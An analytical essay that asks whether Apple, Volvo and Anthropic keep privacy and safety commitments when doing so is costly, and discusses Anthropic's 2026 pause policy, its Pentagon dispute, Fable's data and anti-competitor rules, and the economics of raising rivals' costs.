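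The speed limit was partly a response to Volvo's 2020 target of no deaths or serious injuries, which the company was about to miss. Volvo conceded in 2019 that better technology alone would not achieve the target, because people speed, drive drunk and look at their phones. The American death rates for its 2023 models are very low but not zero. Missing the target had no consequences for Volvo, since it had never said what it would do if it failed. The engineering effort was real, but a target without consequences is weak evidence of how much a company would sacrifice to meet it.

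Lidar, a sensor that maps the road with laser pulses, was a better test. When Volvo introduced the electric EX90 in 2022, it made a lidar unit from the American firm Luminar standard and said that such sensing could cut crashes causing death or serious injury by up to 20%. In late 2025 it removed the sensor from new cars. Volvo said it wanted to limit its exposure to supply problems and blamed Luminar for breaking its contract. Luminar, which had claimed damages from Volvo, filed for bankruptcy that December.

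Both explanations may be true, but Volvo was also carrying out an 18-billion-kronor savings plan and had announced 3,000 job cuts. It could have looked for another supplier. Volvo had told buyers the sensor might prevent a fifth of the worst crashes, so unless it had stopped believing that figure, it gave up rather quickly. Later buyers lost whatever protection the sensor would have given them.

### The first Claude

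Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic delayed the first Claude model by roughly six months. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he cited the delay in response to cynics who regard the company's mission as marketing. He said that Anthropic had been unsure how safe the model was, and that waiting had "real commercial consequences, but set the culture of the company".

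Those consequences are much easier to see now than in 2022. OpenAI's staff did not expect ChatGPT to become as popular as it did, so Anthropic can hardly have known how much it was giving up. It had no established customers to lose, and many of the researchers it wanted to hire approved of caution. Even so, most young companies with a finished product and a bigger rival would have released it, so the decision counts mildly against the prediction.

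Amodei also told the council that Anthropic's commitments had, "fingers crossed", held up pretty well so far. That was in early 2025.

### One week in February 2026

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic withdrew its best-known commitment. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that since 2023 the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which links model capabilities to required safeguards, had obliged it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger. The third version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), instead contains recommendations for the industry, a plan for the company's own safety work and a system of risk reports with some outside review.

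Anthropic's reason was competition. In a policy passage quoted by PC Gamer, the company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that promising to act alone made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

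Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the announcement showed Anthropic was "open for business". She thought the company had always worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about present harms such as fraud, and was now dropping a pretense that no longer benefited it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz was angrier about the broken promise but gave Anthropic credit for breaking it openly. He thought the company had replaced firm limits with its own judgment about whether its arguments were reasonable.

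Anthropic may well be right that a lone pause could leave the field to less careful companies. But this was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and won admiration for it. The old policy allowed for changes if competitors failed to make similar commitments, which Anthropic had hoped they would make. The biggest change was in how much money a pause could cost. In 2023 a pause would have stopped a small company. By February 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, mostly because they expected its growth to continue, and its models were getting close to abilities for which it might have no adequate safeguards. Keeping the promise could have cost shareholders and staff nearly everything they hoped to earn. Anthropic dropped it, which shifted risk onto people who own no shares and may never use Claude. No other decision by Anthropic fits the prediction as well, although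 the six-week training delay it announced in November shows it can still slow down without a rule.

Also on that Tuesday, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until Friday to let the Pentagon use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon did not allow the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human. The Pentagon threatened to stop using Claude and label the company a supply-chain risk if Anthropic refused. It also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to force Anthropic to comply.

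Amodei refused on Thursday. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he gave a different reason for each exception. He thought mass surveillance of Americans was wrong even where it was legal, because AI can combine location records, browsing histories and other data that the government is already allowed to buy without a warrant. This objection protects people who have no part in the contract. He thought autonomous weapons might one day be necessary, but that current AI was too unreliable and would put soldiers and civilians at risk, an objection that is partly about selling a product that works.

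Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in either use (Fortune, 2026). According to Common Dreams, he also said the Pentagon would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions. The two sides were therefore arguing less about what Claude would do than about who could forbid it. Ben Thompson takes a similar view in Stratechery, writing that Anthropic believes it should have the final say over how people use its models. He thinks the company's later plan to secretly weaken Fable for some users confirmed the government's fear that Anthropic could not be a dependable supplier.

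### What the refusal cost

On Friday, February 27, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude. Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's contractors and their partners to have no commercial dealings with Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*. JURIST's *Anthropic sues US Defense Department over ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) noted that OpenAI made a new agreement with the Pentagon.

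The formal letter Anthropic received on March 4 was much narrower than Hegseth's order. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the vast majority of them were unaffected, since the label covered only work done directly under Pentagon contracts. He also apologized for the tone of a leaked internal post and offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost while it changed providers, but he did not drop the two exceptions.

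The following Monday, Anthropic's executives gave a court a more alarming account. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* reports that the finance chief, Krishna Rao, estimated the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Both accounts could be true, because customers might avoid Claude even where the label did not apply. But each also suited its audience, since Anthropic needed to reassure customers and to persuade the judge that the harm was serious.

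The losses the executives could name were smaller. One partner switched to a rival model for work at the Food and Drug Administration, which removed more than $100 million in expected business. Talks worth about $180 million with financial institutions ran into trouble, one customer paused a $15 million contract, and another cut its contract from $10 million to $5 million. These come to about $300 million, some of which Anthropic may have recovered. It also expected to lose more than $150 million a year in Pentagon business. By June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, as Fortune (2026) reported.

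Court rulings have been mixed, partly because the government used two different laws. Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the government's actions in March, calling them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", and ruled for Anthropic again in August. But on September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports the majority's finding that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. This seems to conflict with Amodei's statement that, as far as he knew, the two exceptions had not held up the military's use of Claude, though the blocked tasks may have involved other restrictions.

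The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to do so, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

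Anthropic also gained from the refusal. Downloads of the Claude app roughly doubled in two days, and employees and outside experts praised Amodei. Giving in might have driven away some of the researchers who had joined because of the company's principles. These gains are hard to price, but Anthropic sells some subscriptions below cost, and replacing $2 billion a year at $20 a month would take more than eight million new subscribers, which Amodei could not have counted on when he refused.

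He may have thought at first that the Pentagon was bluffing. His statement called two of its threats contradictory, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. But Anthropic has kept its position for nine months since the government carried out much of what it threatened, so that belief could explain only the first few days.

Anthropic also expects to keep facing consequences for its principles. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company's October prospectus warned of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" because of its public positions. The dangers it listed included investigations, selective enforcement of rules, and worse treatment in contracts or staff visas. Lawyers list many possible dangers in prospectuses, partly to protect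 the company from lawsuits, so the warning alone means little. The stronger evidence is that Anthropic told investors it had funded political groups and spoken out on AI policy, and expected to continue.

### Holding back Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public because it considered the model too dangerous. In June it released Fable 5, a version with safeguards. By waiting, Anthropic gave up about two months of wider sales of its best model.

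Thompson has some sympathy for people who see such warnings as marketing, and an unreleased model said to be too powerful for the public does attract attention. But after using Fable, he found it so capable that he could believe the caution was justified. Delaying Mythos's public release probably cost Anthropic less than it appears to have. Anthropic and its competitors were short of computing power, so the chips that would have run Mythos for the public could earn money running other models.

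Shortly after the release, someone found a way around Fable's guardrails. The US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic also sent senior staff to Washington to argue that the order was a mistake. It said the demonstration it had seen exposed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

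Thompson asks why a company that had warned about the danger would fight a government that took the warning seriously. Anthropic had a fair answer if the evidence was as weak as it claimed. But it had chosen a two-month delay that it could end at any time, and it objected when the government imposed one with no end date. The restrictions had ended by October, since the prospectus then listed their return as a risk.

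### How far the prediction holds

Apple's privacy decisions have tended to follow its business interests. It gave way in China, where a fifth of its revenue was at stake, and kept accepting payments from Google worth a sixth of its operating profit. It stood firm against the FBI when that was good for business. Volvo's speed limit fits the same pattern, and its decision to drop lidar probably does too.

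*Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) reports that investor presentations had projected $26 billion in revenue for Anthropic in 2026. If "multiple billions" meant $2 billion to $5 billion, the Pentagon refusal put between 8% and 19% of that at risk. The upper figure is about the share Apple had at stake in China. Anthropic took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of the year, so it could afford the refusal, but nobody knew that in February. Dubach concludes that safety has become a constraint for which investors should lower their valuation of the company, and thinks Anthropic will most likely lose ground to less scrupulous rivals. Its sales so far show little sign of this.

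Ownership may explain part of the difference from Apple. Anthropic was still private when Amodei refused, and under the terms of its share sale, a company controlled by Anthropic's founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Cook would have had a harder time telling Apple's shareholders that he had given up China. Anthropic did cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, which Amodei says meant turning away several hundred million dollars. But it had no factories in China and had commercial reasons to keep Claude away from Chinese competitors.

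The two decisions of February 2026 also differ in how much Anthropic stood to lose. Losing the Pentagon and some nervous customers would hurt the company but leave most of its business intact, whereas pausing while its rivals kept going might have ended its place at the frontier. Under the costly-signal condition, the refusal suggests that Anthropic will accept losses for its principles that exceed what it gains in reputation, and the dropped promise suggests that there is a limit to the losses it will accept. A limit at that point is a serious weakness in a developer that expects its own technology to become very dangerous.

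| Decision | At stake for the company | Who mainly bore the cost | What the company did | Fits the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple: FBI, 2016 | Legal fees, publicity | Investigators, victims' families | Refused | Yes |
| Apple: iCloud in China, 2018 | A fifth of revenue | Chinese users | Moved data and keys | Yes |
| Apple: Google search | A sixth of operating profit | Users who keep the default | Kept the payments | Yes |
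| Apple: photo scanning, 2021–22 | Some reputation | Abused children | Dropped the plan | Weak test |
| Apple: Britain, 2025 | Legal trouble in one market | British users | Withdrew the setting, built no back door | Mostly |
| Apple: AI | Late features | iPhone owners | Licensed Gemini, kept its privacy system | Weak test |
| Volvo: speed limit, 2020 | A few buyers | Fast drivers | Kept it | Yes |
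| Volvo: no deaths by 2020 | Almost nothing | People hurt in crashes | Missed the target | Weak test |
| Volvo: lidar, 2025 | Costs, supply problems | Later buyers | Removed it | Probably |
| Anthropic: first Claude, 2022 | Unclear then, perhaps billions in hindsight | Anthropic | Waited about six months | Not quite |
| Anthropic: promise to pause, 2026 | Most future income | The public | Dropped it | Yes |
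| Anthropic: Pentagon terms, 2026 | Perhaps 8% to 19% of projected revenue | Anthropic | Refused | No |
| Anthropic: Mythos, 2026 | About two months of wider sales | Anthropic, waiting customers | Held it back, then released a guarded version | Mostly |

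## How a privacy or safety rule can hurt competitors

A rule that a company adopts for privacy or safety can raise its competitors' costs. The company may then profit from the rule even if none of its customers care about the principle behind it. By contrast, competitors were mostly uninvolved when Apple moved its Chinese users' encryption keys and when Anthropic refused the Pentagon.

### Raising rivals' costs

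*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares raising competitors' costs with the better-known tactic of cutting prices until they give up. Cutting prices is risky because the large company sells the most, so it loses money fastest and may never earn it back. Raising competitors' costs can be profitable immediately. Competitors produce less, so the large company can charge more or take some of their sales, even if they stay in business. For example, it can persuade suppliers to refuse to sell to a competitor. It can also support a compulsory product standard, which can shut competitors out while costing the company almost nothing.

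People often sum up the theory by saying that a rule benefits its author if it raises competitors' costs by more than the author's own. The condition in the paper is stricter. It assumes one large company that sets the price and many small ones that follow. When the small companies' costs rise, only part of the increase reaches the market price, and the large company gains only from that part. Let *r* be what the rule adds to a small company's cost of making one more unit, and *o* what it adds to the large company's average cost. If the rule leaves demand unchanged, it is sure to pay when

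*o* < *r* / (1 + *e* / ((1 − *s*) *k*)).

*s* is the large company's market share, *e* measures how strongly buyers cut back when the price rises, and *k* measures how strongly the small companies expand when it rises. Suppose the large company has half the market (*s* = 0.5), and a 1% price rise cuts purchases by 1% (*e* = 1) and makes small companies expand by 2% (*k* = 2). The bottom of the fraction is then 2. A rule that costs small companies $10 a unit raises the price by about $5, so the large company gains if the rule adds less than $5 a unit to its own cost. If the 1% price rise cuts purchases by only 0.25% (*e* = 0.25), that limit rises to $8.

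The formula does not include the rule's purpose, so a rule that saved lives could benefit its author in the same way as one that did nothing.

### What changed on the iPhone in 2021

Every iPhone has an advertising identifier, a code that apps can use to recognize the phone. Suppose a shoe shop advertised on Instagram in 2020. Instagram recorded that the advertisement had appeared on a certain phone, and the shop's app recorded that someone had bought boots on the same phone. The shop sent its record to Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook. Meta matched the two records, learned that the advertisement had worked, and could look for similar people to show it to next.

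Under App Tracking Transparency, which Apple introduced on April 26, 2021, an app needs the user's permission to use the phone's advertising code. If the user refuses, the app receives only zeros, and Apple's rules forbid it to identify the user some other way. Meta still has a record of who saw the advertisement, and the shop of who bought boots, but they can no longer easily match the two. Apple offered a substitute that reports results late and without identifying anyone.

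Nils Wernerfelt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Meta, estimated what advertisers lose without such data. For more than 70,000 advertisers, they compared ads targeted with data from outside Meta's apps to ads targeted using only clicks inside them. Without the outside data, the typical cost of winning one extra customer rose from about $44 to $60, and small advertisers were hurt most. The study measured a complete loss of outside data, which is more than Apple's rule caused, and Meta had an interest in the result. But Guy Aridor and colleagues found a similar pattern among online shops after the rule took effect. Clicks on the Meta ads that depended most on outside data fell by more than a third, and shops that relied heavily on Meta, especially small ones, lost revenue.

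The effect on apps was milder. Cheyre and colleagues found little sign that developers had abandoned the iPhone. Reinhold Kesler found that more apps began charging their users. This benefited Apple, which takes a commission of up to 30% on most digital purchases in apps but nothing from the advertisements that other companies show there.

In February 2022 Meta's finance chief, David Wehner, estimated that Apple's changes would cost the company about $10 billion in revenue that year, roughly 8% of its 2021 revenue. Its shares fell by about a quarter the next day. The forecast came from a company that had to explain a weak outlook and was also losing young people's attention to TikTok. Meta's revenue fell by 1% in 2022 and then grew by 16% in 2023, after the company had rebuilt its advertising system to rely more on machine learning and less on the missing data, a change that a small business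 such as a shoe shop could not make.

### Apple's own advertisements

Apple also sells advertisements, mostly in the App Store's search results. It defines tracking as linking a user's data with data from other companies, so choosing advertisements based on what people had done in its own store did not count as tracking, and Apple did not have to show the prompt. At first it asked for no permission. Since iOS 15 (September 2021), it has asked a separate question about "personalized ads". Baviskar and colleagues found that more people agree to that wording than to being "tracked".

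The *Financial Times* reported in October 2021 that Apple's advertisements accounted for 58% of the iPhone app downloads that came from clicking on an advertisement, up from 17% a year earlier, according to the measurement firm Branch. Those figures probably exaggerate the change, because the rule made it harder to link downloads to other companies' advertisements, which may have persuaded as many people as before.

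Apple does not publish its advertising revenue, but Bloomberg estimated it in 2022 at about $4 billion a year, around 1% of the company's total revenue. Selling 2% more iPhones would have brought in as much, so Apple probably did not design the rule mainly to sell advertisements. In the small market for advertisements that promote apps, though, the rule easily met Salop and Scheffman's condition, because it raised other sellers' costs and added almost nothing to Apple's.

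### Fines in France and Italy

Associations of advertisers, publishers and agencies complained to France's competition authority about Apple's app tracking rule in October 2020, before it took effect. In March 2025 the authority fined Apple €150 million. In *Targeted advertising*, the authority says it accepted the rule's aim but objected to how Apple had carried it out. CPO Magazine's *150 Million Euro Antitrust Fine for Apple Over App Tracking Tool* instead describes the authority as finding that the prompt protected privacy too well.

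Permission given through Apple's prompt does not satisfy French data-protection law, so apps have to ask again in their own window. Users can refuse tracking once but have to agree to it twice. Apple has to ask only once for its own advertisements. The Autorité de la concurrence concluded that this did the most harm to small publishers, which have little data of their own. An advertising firm told the authority that Meta and Google could still follow what people did after seeing an advertisement. If so, the rule that cost Meta billions may have hurt the companies trying to compete with it even more.

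The French data-protection regulator, which has no reason to favor advertisers, said that small changes to Apple's prompt would remove the second question without reducing the prompt's protection. This is the most damaging evidence against Apple, because it means that some of the burden on publishers did nothing to protect privacy.

Italy's competition authority fined Apple €98.6 million in December 2025, also because of the double request. It noted that Apple's commissions and advertising income had benefited. Germany's Federal Cartel Office had reached a preliminary view against Apple in February 2025. It questioned why Apple's definition of tracking left out data Apple combines across its own services. It also counted up to four consecutive consent windows for other companies' apps but no more than two for Apple's. By the end of the year, it was asking publishers and advertisers about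 changes Apple had offered, including more neutral wording and similar designs for all the prompts.

Apple says the rule applies equally to every developer, including Apple, and that it doesn't need to show the prompt itself because it does not track people across other companies' apps. This defense is accurate under the definition of tracking that Apple itself wrote. Apple also says data brokers and advertising firms are attacking the prompt because they want people's data back. In October 2025, it warned that it might have to withdraw the prompt in Europe.

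Apple has appealed its fine in France and said it would appeal the Italian one. In April 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal refused to exclude the advertising associations from the case, and it has not yet decided whether the French fine was justified, according to *Apple fined €150M over App Tracking Transparency*.

### Volvo had no App Store

Volvo does not seem to have used safety in this way. It let other carmakers use its 1959 seat belt design for free, which lowered their costs. It also had much less opportunity than Apple to hurt competitors. Other carmakers don't need Volvo's permission to sell their cars, so Volvo could have burdened them only by persuading a government to do it.

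The nearest example is a pollution rule. In September 2025 Volvo Cars was among more than 150 companies that urged the European Union to keep its plan to end sales of new petrol and diesel cars by 2035. Volvo had invested heavily in electric cars, and a delay would have helped carmakers that had not. A company that has already paid to meet a standard often stands to gain when the law makes its competitors meet it too.

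### Fable's data rule

Anthropic's position is somewhere between Apple's and Volvo's. Other AI companies can sell their models without Anthropic's permission, but some want to use Anthropic's models to build their own. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it introduced two rules for safety reasons, one about customers' data and one about competitors.

The data rule, under which Anthropic keeps records of all use for 30 days, made no difference to ordinary users, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. It affected businesses that had negotiated zero data retention, under which Anthropic kept nothing. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* pointed out that the rule overrode those businesses' existing agreements.

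Anthropic's safety reason for storing conversations is that a system that deletes each exchange immediately would miss two kinds of misuse. Some attackers send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one will get through, and an espionage campaign may look harmless until someone compares many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that by default none of its staff can read the stored conversations, that a few approved reviewers can look at flagged ones, and that each time they do so is recorded in a log they cannot alter.

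Thompson thinks the data is too valuable for Anthropic to ignore and expected the company to start training on the stored conversations eventually, unless the rule drove away many customers. In September Anthropic denied that training was the motive for the rule and said it would never train on business customers' data without their permission.

Whatever Anthropic's motive, the rule made Fable less attractive without raising any competitor's costs, and OpenAI took advantage. In August, OpenAI previewed a system meant to detect misuse across many requests without giving the company access to customers' prompts, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). In a risk report that month, which Axios quotes, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors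 do not follow)". The rule could therefore give Anthropic a commercial interest in regulation, because if a law made every frontier developer keep such records, Anthropic would no longer lose customers by keeping them.

Anthropic did lose some business. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known AI benchmark, declined to run its verified tests on Fable because Anthropic would have held a copy of its secret questions. Hammond (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, cited data on 70,000 companies from the payments company Ramp. More than two months after the launch, Fable's share of these companies' spending on Anthropic's products had leveled off at about 11%. Previously, customers had usually moved to the most powerful model when a new one came out.

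Most of that disappointment was about price. Analysts and investors told Hammond that Fable was expensive and that older models could do most of the work. Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5 overtook Fable within weeks. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, did say the data rules had held Fable back, but he attributed them to the Trump administration. Anthropic presents the rule as its own, and it applied from launch day, before the government ordered the model suspended.

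The data retention rule was a particular problem for banks and other regulated companies, many of which must control who sees their records. In September, Anthropic announced customer-controlled storage, and it let eligible customers use Fable without retention until that storage was ready. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* describes this exemption as a response to pushback from businesses. Bonifacic (2026) reported on November 23 in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that business customers could now keep their prompts and responses on their own servers. The minimum retention period for everyone else is still 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

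### Fable's limits on building rival models

The second rule was aimed directly at competitors. Anthropic's terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and OpenAI has a similar ban. Anthropic also built the restriction into Fable. Software would detect requests about topics such as training a large model from scratch or designing AI chips, and make Fable worse at helping with them.

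According to the original text, which Willison (2026) copied before Anthropic rewrote it, these limits would "not be visible to the user". Fable would still help, but Anthropic would make the help less effective by altering the request, interfering with the model's internal activity or slightly retraining the model. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

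Researchers objected at once. A customer whose experiment failed could not tell whether the idea was bad or Fable's hidden limit had caused the failure, and anyone flagged by mistake would not know to complain. Within 48 hours Anthropic replaced the hidden limit with the visible switch to an older model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as revised on June 11, says that developers using the company's API get a refusal with a reason by default instead.

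The restriction is close to one of Salop and Scheffman's examples, in which suppliers refuse to sell to a competitor. It hurts a new company trying to catch up more than it hurts OpenAI or Google, which can write their code with their own strong models instead of Fable.

Stratechery takes the episode as proof that Anthropic does not think anyone else should make frontier models. Anthropic's stated worry about developers with weaker safeguards is narrower, though it is also concerned about the overall pace of AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thinks the motive was probably some of each and that both are legitimate. He considers only the secrecy a serious mistake.

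If Anthropic were concerned only about poor safeguards, it could exempt careful competitors from its limits on AI development. It plans a similar exception for vetted biologists, who would get access to abilities it withholds from the public, but it mentions no such exception in its explanation of these limits. If the concern is the overall pace of AI development, even careful competitors would add to the problem, but so does Anthropic, which uses its best models to speed up its own research. The limits make sense as a safety measure only to someone who already believes that Anthropic should be ahead. Anthropic's leaders believe this, so the commercial and safety explanations are hard to separate.

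### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a company or industry gets regulation to serve its own interests. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In his view, Anthropic frightens the government into passing strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, which would eliminate start-ups and freely available models. He repeated the charge in August 2026, after leaving that post, and warned that a "DMV for AI" would leave models waiting in line for approval while China carried on.

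Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down the largest developers and give smaller ones an advantage (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget. California's 2025 disclosure law, which Anthropic endorsed, applies its heaviest requirements only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

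That answers most, but not all, of the charge about start-ups. If following such a law costs $20 million a year regardless of a company's size, the cost is about 0.03% of revenue for Anthropic, at the $65 billion annual rate it had reached by July. For a company that has just passed $500 million in annual revenue, it is 4%. An exemption protects the smallest companies but leaves the heaviest burden on those just big enough to threaten the largest. Kahn accepts that large companies find rules easier to follow, and says restaurant chains have the same advantage. San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and few people want to abolish food inspections. The comparison is only partly fair, because opening a restaurant does not take billions of dollars' worth of chips.

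Sacks would have a stronger case if he concentrated on export controls. Anthropic has long urged the United States to keep advanced AI chips out of China. The burden falls almost entirely on Chinese developers, which make the best of the cheap, downloadable models that compete with Claude. The controls barely burden Anthropic and may even make chips easier for it to buy. Many people with no commercial stake also support the controls on national security grounds, but of Anthropic's policies, this one best fits the theory of raising rivals' costs. Sacks has said less about it, perhaps because he shares the aim of beating China.

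### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would inspect the developers and could accept payment from them, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department.

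Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill does not look like an attempt to burden competitors with regulation. Evaluators would not need a license, and the government would have to convince a court before stopping a model, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The loudest critics wanted tougher rules for AI companies. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress. He argued that it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today, and that passing it could block stronger laws later.

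Hashim also accuses Anthropic of putting its business first, but Sacks thinks it wants heavy rules because they would hurt its competitors more, while Hashim thinks it wants light rules because heavy ones would hurt Anthropic itself. The draft supports Hashim. Anthropic also had a recent reason to want the courts involved, because the government had given no details of its concern in its June order against Fable. Under the draft, the government would have needed evidence of a grave and imminent danger.

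Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the draft contained "sensible policies" that the company had been promoting openly since June. Anthropic agreed to rewrite one part, which would have overridden some state laws, because the wording was not precise enough. Replacing many state rules with one national rule would save every AI company money, and would probably help small companies most, since they can least afford to follow several sets of rules. This also counts against Sacks's position, but it would not reassure Hashim.

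### Whether a milder rule would have worked

A rule can both protect people and favor the company that wrote it, so evidence of one effect is not evidence against the other. There is evidence that Apple's prompt did both. Bo Bian and colleagues compared American postal areas and estimated that a 10% larger share of iPhone users meant about 3% fewer complaints of financial fraud after the rule took effect, presumably because less personal data was circulating. The protection was incomplete, however. Oxford researchers compared 1,759 apps before and after the change and found that the number of tracking tools in them had barely changed, and that a few apps were secretly identifying phones by other means. Less fraud is still a benefit, even if Apple's only motive was to hurt Meta.

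The French regulators asked whether a milder rule would have protected people equally well. Asking this is a better way to find evidence of self-interest than guessing at motives. Apple could have dropped the second request without weakening anyone's privacy, but it kept the request for years.

Anthropic's data rule looks less self-serving. Within three months, the company offered, at no charge, a version that let customers store the records themselves, so it could look for attacks without holding the data Thompson thought it wanted. A company that mainly wanted the data would have resisted longer, although lost sales and OpenAI's competing system gave Anthropic good commercial reasons to hurry.

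The limits on building rival models are harder to judge. Anthropic quickly replaced a hidden limit with a visible one, which is milder but blocks the same requests. It has not tried the even milder option of exempting competitors with good safeguards. Only Anthropic can see which requests its software stops, so outsiders cannot tell whether the rule has slowed down reckless developers or just inconvenienced careful ones.

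## Whether rivals and lawmakers follow

Volvo says it let other carmakers use its best-known invention, the three-point seat belt, for free rather than charging for the design or keeping it to itself. Many still took years to fit it. The belt's history shows how a safety practice can spread through an industry. One company demonstrates that it works, a few others copy it, and eventually the law requires it. By then, the first company has lost much of its lead. Dario Amodei hopes that AI developers will copy each other's safety practices in a similar way.

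### The belt that Volvo gave away

Volvo built on earlier seat-belt work by Sweden's state power company, Vattenfall, which in the mid-1950s wanted to protect staff who drove for work. The carmakers it approached thought belts would frighten motorists, and airlines had a similar worry about mentioning safety. Two Vattenfall engineers therefore designed a diagonal chest belt themselves and tested it by dropping cars with dummies inside from a crane. A surgeon who advised Vattenfall persuaded Volvo's new head, Gunnar Engellau, to take up the idea. *The seat belt* (Andréasson and Bäckström 2000), a history that Vattenfall published, adds that the power company left the next step, a three-point belt, to industry.

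People wearing the diagonal belt could still fly out of the car if a door burst open, as Bohlin (1977) recalled in *Fifteen Years with the Three-Point Safety Belt*. To prevent this, he designed a single strap that starts behind the shoulder, crosses the chest to a buckle beside the opposite hip, and returns across the hips to the side where it began. It presses on the ribcage and pelvis, which can take a heavy load. All three of its mountings are on the body of the car. Bohlin explained in *Safety belt*, his American patent, that earlier belts combining a chest strap with a hip strap compressed the spine and put much of the force on the back of the seat, which could bend or break loose. The wearer could fasten the new belt with one hand.

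Most of the evidence that Volvo licensed its seat belt patent for free comes from Volvo itself, decades later. Volvo (2009) called it an "open patent" that anyone could use, and Volvo Group's *The three points that saved one million lives* repeats that the company asked for no payment. Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin* dates the decision to about 1963, while Volvo implies that the design was free from the start. Bohlin's own history from 1977 does not mention the free license. There is less support for the popular account that Volvo gave up a fortune because it decided the belt was worth more as a free lifesaver. Truth or Fiction, a fact-checking site, traced that wording to a British car site's 2013 article.

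Volvo probably let its rivals use the design, since no account describes it charging anyone. But it may have given up less money than people assume. Bohlin pointed out that a Frenchman had patented a harness with lap and chest straps in 1903, and according to the Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention*, it was not certain that Bohlin would get a patent. Competitors could also try to design around the patent, and Ford applied to patent its own harness in 1964.

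### From a free design to a legal requirement

Volvo made the three-point belt standard in Sweden in 1959 and in the United States in 1963. By 1961 more than three-quarters of new cars in Sweden had seat belts, according to the German patent office (DPMA, *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*), although many were the older diagonal kind. American carmakers were slower. Most fitted lap belts in the front seats in 1964, according to RoSPA's *Seat Belts*, but a lap belt does not hold the chest.

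The patent was therefore not the main obstacle. Belts cost money to fit, and most drivers didn't wear them and so were unlikely to pay extra for them. Even in Volvos in Sweden, only 25% to 30% of people in the front seats wore a belt in the mid-1960s.

Volvo then produced evidence in Bohlin (1967), *A Statistical Analysis of 28,000 Accident Cases*, which covered 37,511 people in the front seats of crashed Volvos. Nobody wearing a belt died in a crash below 60 mph, while people without one died at all speeds. People used only 26% of the belts, though later retellings sometimes imply that everybody in the study was belted. Because people chose whether to buckle up, the belted group may have contained a larger share of careful drivers.

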